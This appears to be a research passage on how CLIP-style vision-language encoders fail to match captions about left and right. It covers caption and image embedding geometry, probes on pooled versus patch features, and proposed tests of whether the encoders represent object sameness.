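CLIP's image-caption scores failed to distinguish left from right on the same clean photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou took a caption such as "a mug to the left of a chair" and checked whether a matching photograph scored above its mirror image. They repeated the test with the opposite caption to correct for any tendency to score one image higher regardless of the caption. After this correction, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%.

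Poor caption wording wasn't the main cause of the low accuracy. In a search of a million captions for a pair that worked on object pairs outside the selection set, nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, a convolutional encoder, the search found caption pairs with a median accuracy of 68%. The best ones were awkward sentences that people are unlikely to type.

The text encoders gave captions with "left" and captions with "right" nearly the same vector, with cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. The small remaining difference was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates left from right in the image embeddings. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this an access failure because the image embedding contains the information, but comparing it with captions doesn't recover it.

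They could predict the size of the failure from the geometry alone. Let δ be the difference between the two caption vectors, Δμ the difference between the average image embeddings of the two classes, and Σ the covariance of the embeddings within a class. If the embeddings in each class follow a bell curve, the expected accuracy is

Φ( δ·Δμ / (2√(δᵀΣδ)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is small if the captions point the wrong way. The denominator is large if irrelevant differences between images vary a lot along δ. On average, the prediction was within 1.6 points of the observed accuracy for left and right. For the best possible δ, the formula gives about 94%, compared with an observed average of 50%.

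Training on more captions about left and right didn't improve accuracy. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation, up to 100%. Accuracy averaged 50.0% and didn't rise with that share.

Contrastive training can teach left-right relations in a simpler setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small image and text encoders on strips of ten pixels, where each object was a single pixel. The models learned to match strips with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". They also succeeded with pairs whose objects had appeared only singly during training. Greater variety of objects helped much more than greater variety of positions. In a reduced version of the image encoder, attention scores increased towards one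 side of the strip, and removing this slope lowered left-right accuracy to about 50%.

These newly trained toy models show that an encoder trained with a contrastive loss can learn a relation in a form that can be matched to captions, but we can't infer from them what frozen CLIP embeddings contain.

### Information that pooling may lose

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background in four arrangements, placing object A to the right of, below, to the left of or above object B. Probes on the pooled embeddings distinguished horizontal from vertical pairs almost perfectly, but for nine of the ten encoders they were near chance at identifying which object was on which side. More flexible probes did no better. A readout of the patch features, however, identified which of the four arrangements was shown 81% to 99% of the time.

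That readout has no trained parameters. For each object name, it measures how well every patch matches the name, then averages the patches' horizontal positions, weighted by those matches. If pⱼ is the feature vector of patch j, xⱼ its horizontal position and t the text vector for the name, the result is

m(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ (pⱼ·t)

where N is the number of patches. If m is larger for "chair" than for "mug", the readout places the mug on the left. Vertical positions work the same way.

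On cluttered everyday photographs, linear probes on the pooled embeddings also scored at chance (48% to 53%). When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou kept only the most frequent pairs of object categories, the pooled probes still scored at most 54%, while the patch readout scored 72% to 75%. They conclude that pooling preserves left-right information in clean photographs but loses it in the composites and the cluttered scenes.

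That conclusion depends partly on what information the probes received. The patch readout receives the names of both objects in order, but an image-only probe receives nothing that identifies the subject. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat counts as "left" if the dog is the subject but "right" if the cat is. If either object could be the subject, an image-only probe would perform at chance even if the embedding recorded the arrangement perfectly. This should matter less in the clean photographs if the subject is recognisable as the kind of thing that moves, such as a blanket beside a chair. Training a separate probe for each pair of objects and testing it on new pictures of that pair would make the comparison fairer.

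"A matches B" means the same as "B matches A", so sameness doesn't depend on which object is the subject. A low score from a pooled same-different probe therefore can't be due to missing information about which object that is.

### Applying these tests to sameness

A comparison between patch features and the pooled embedding needs more care for sameness than for left and right. If a quadratic probe receives the features of both objects separately, it can compare them itself. It might succeed even on raw pixels, since two identical objects match pixel for pixel. A better test would train a linear probe to predict whether the two objects match from the patch features of only one. The probe couldn't compare the objects itself, so it would succeed only if attention had already brought the result into those patches. If it worked on a new kind of object but a probe on the pooled embedding didn't,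 pooling would be a likely reason the information was lost.

Comparing linear with quadratic probes on the pooled embedding would show how much of the comparison between objects the encoder leaves to the probe. If only the quadratic probe transferred to new kinds of objects, the embedding would describe both objects well enough to compare them, but would not contain the result in a form a linear probe could read. A full quadratic probe on 512 coordinates has a weight for each of 131,328 distinct products, far more than the 6,400 training images in the original experiment, so its weights would have to be restricted. The test would also need an untrained encoder as a baseline.

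Researchers could test captions by ranking images instead of choosing between two captions. Given the caption "two identical objects", an image of two copies of A or two copies of B should score above an image of A with B. Ranking needs no threshold, and repeating it with "two different objects" would reveal any general preference for simpler images. If probes succeeded on a new kind of object but captions failed, researchers could train a matrix like the one Koishigarina and colleagues used to test whether a linear change to the caption embeddings is enough to make the captions work. They would need to train the matrix on one kind of object and test it on another, because it might otherwise learn only a shortcut.

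Even if CLIP can't match images to captions that say whether two objects are the same, words such as "same" may still have taught it the relation. The left-right results show that an image encoder can represent a relation even when the text embeddings for that relation don't point in the right direction. Success with captions would be more informative, especially on plain line drawings, where counting colours can't reveal whether the objects are the same.
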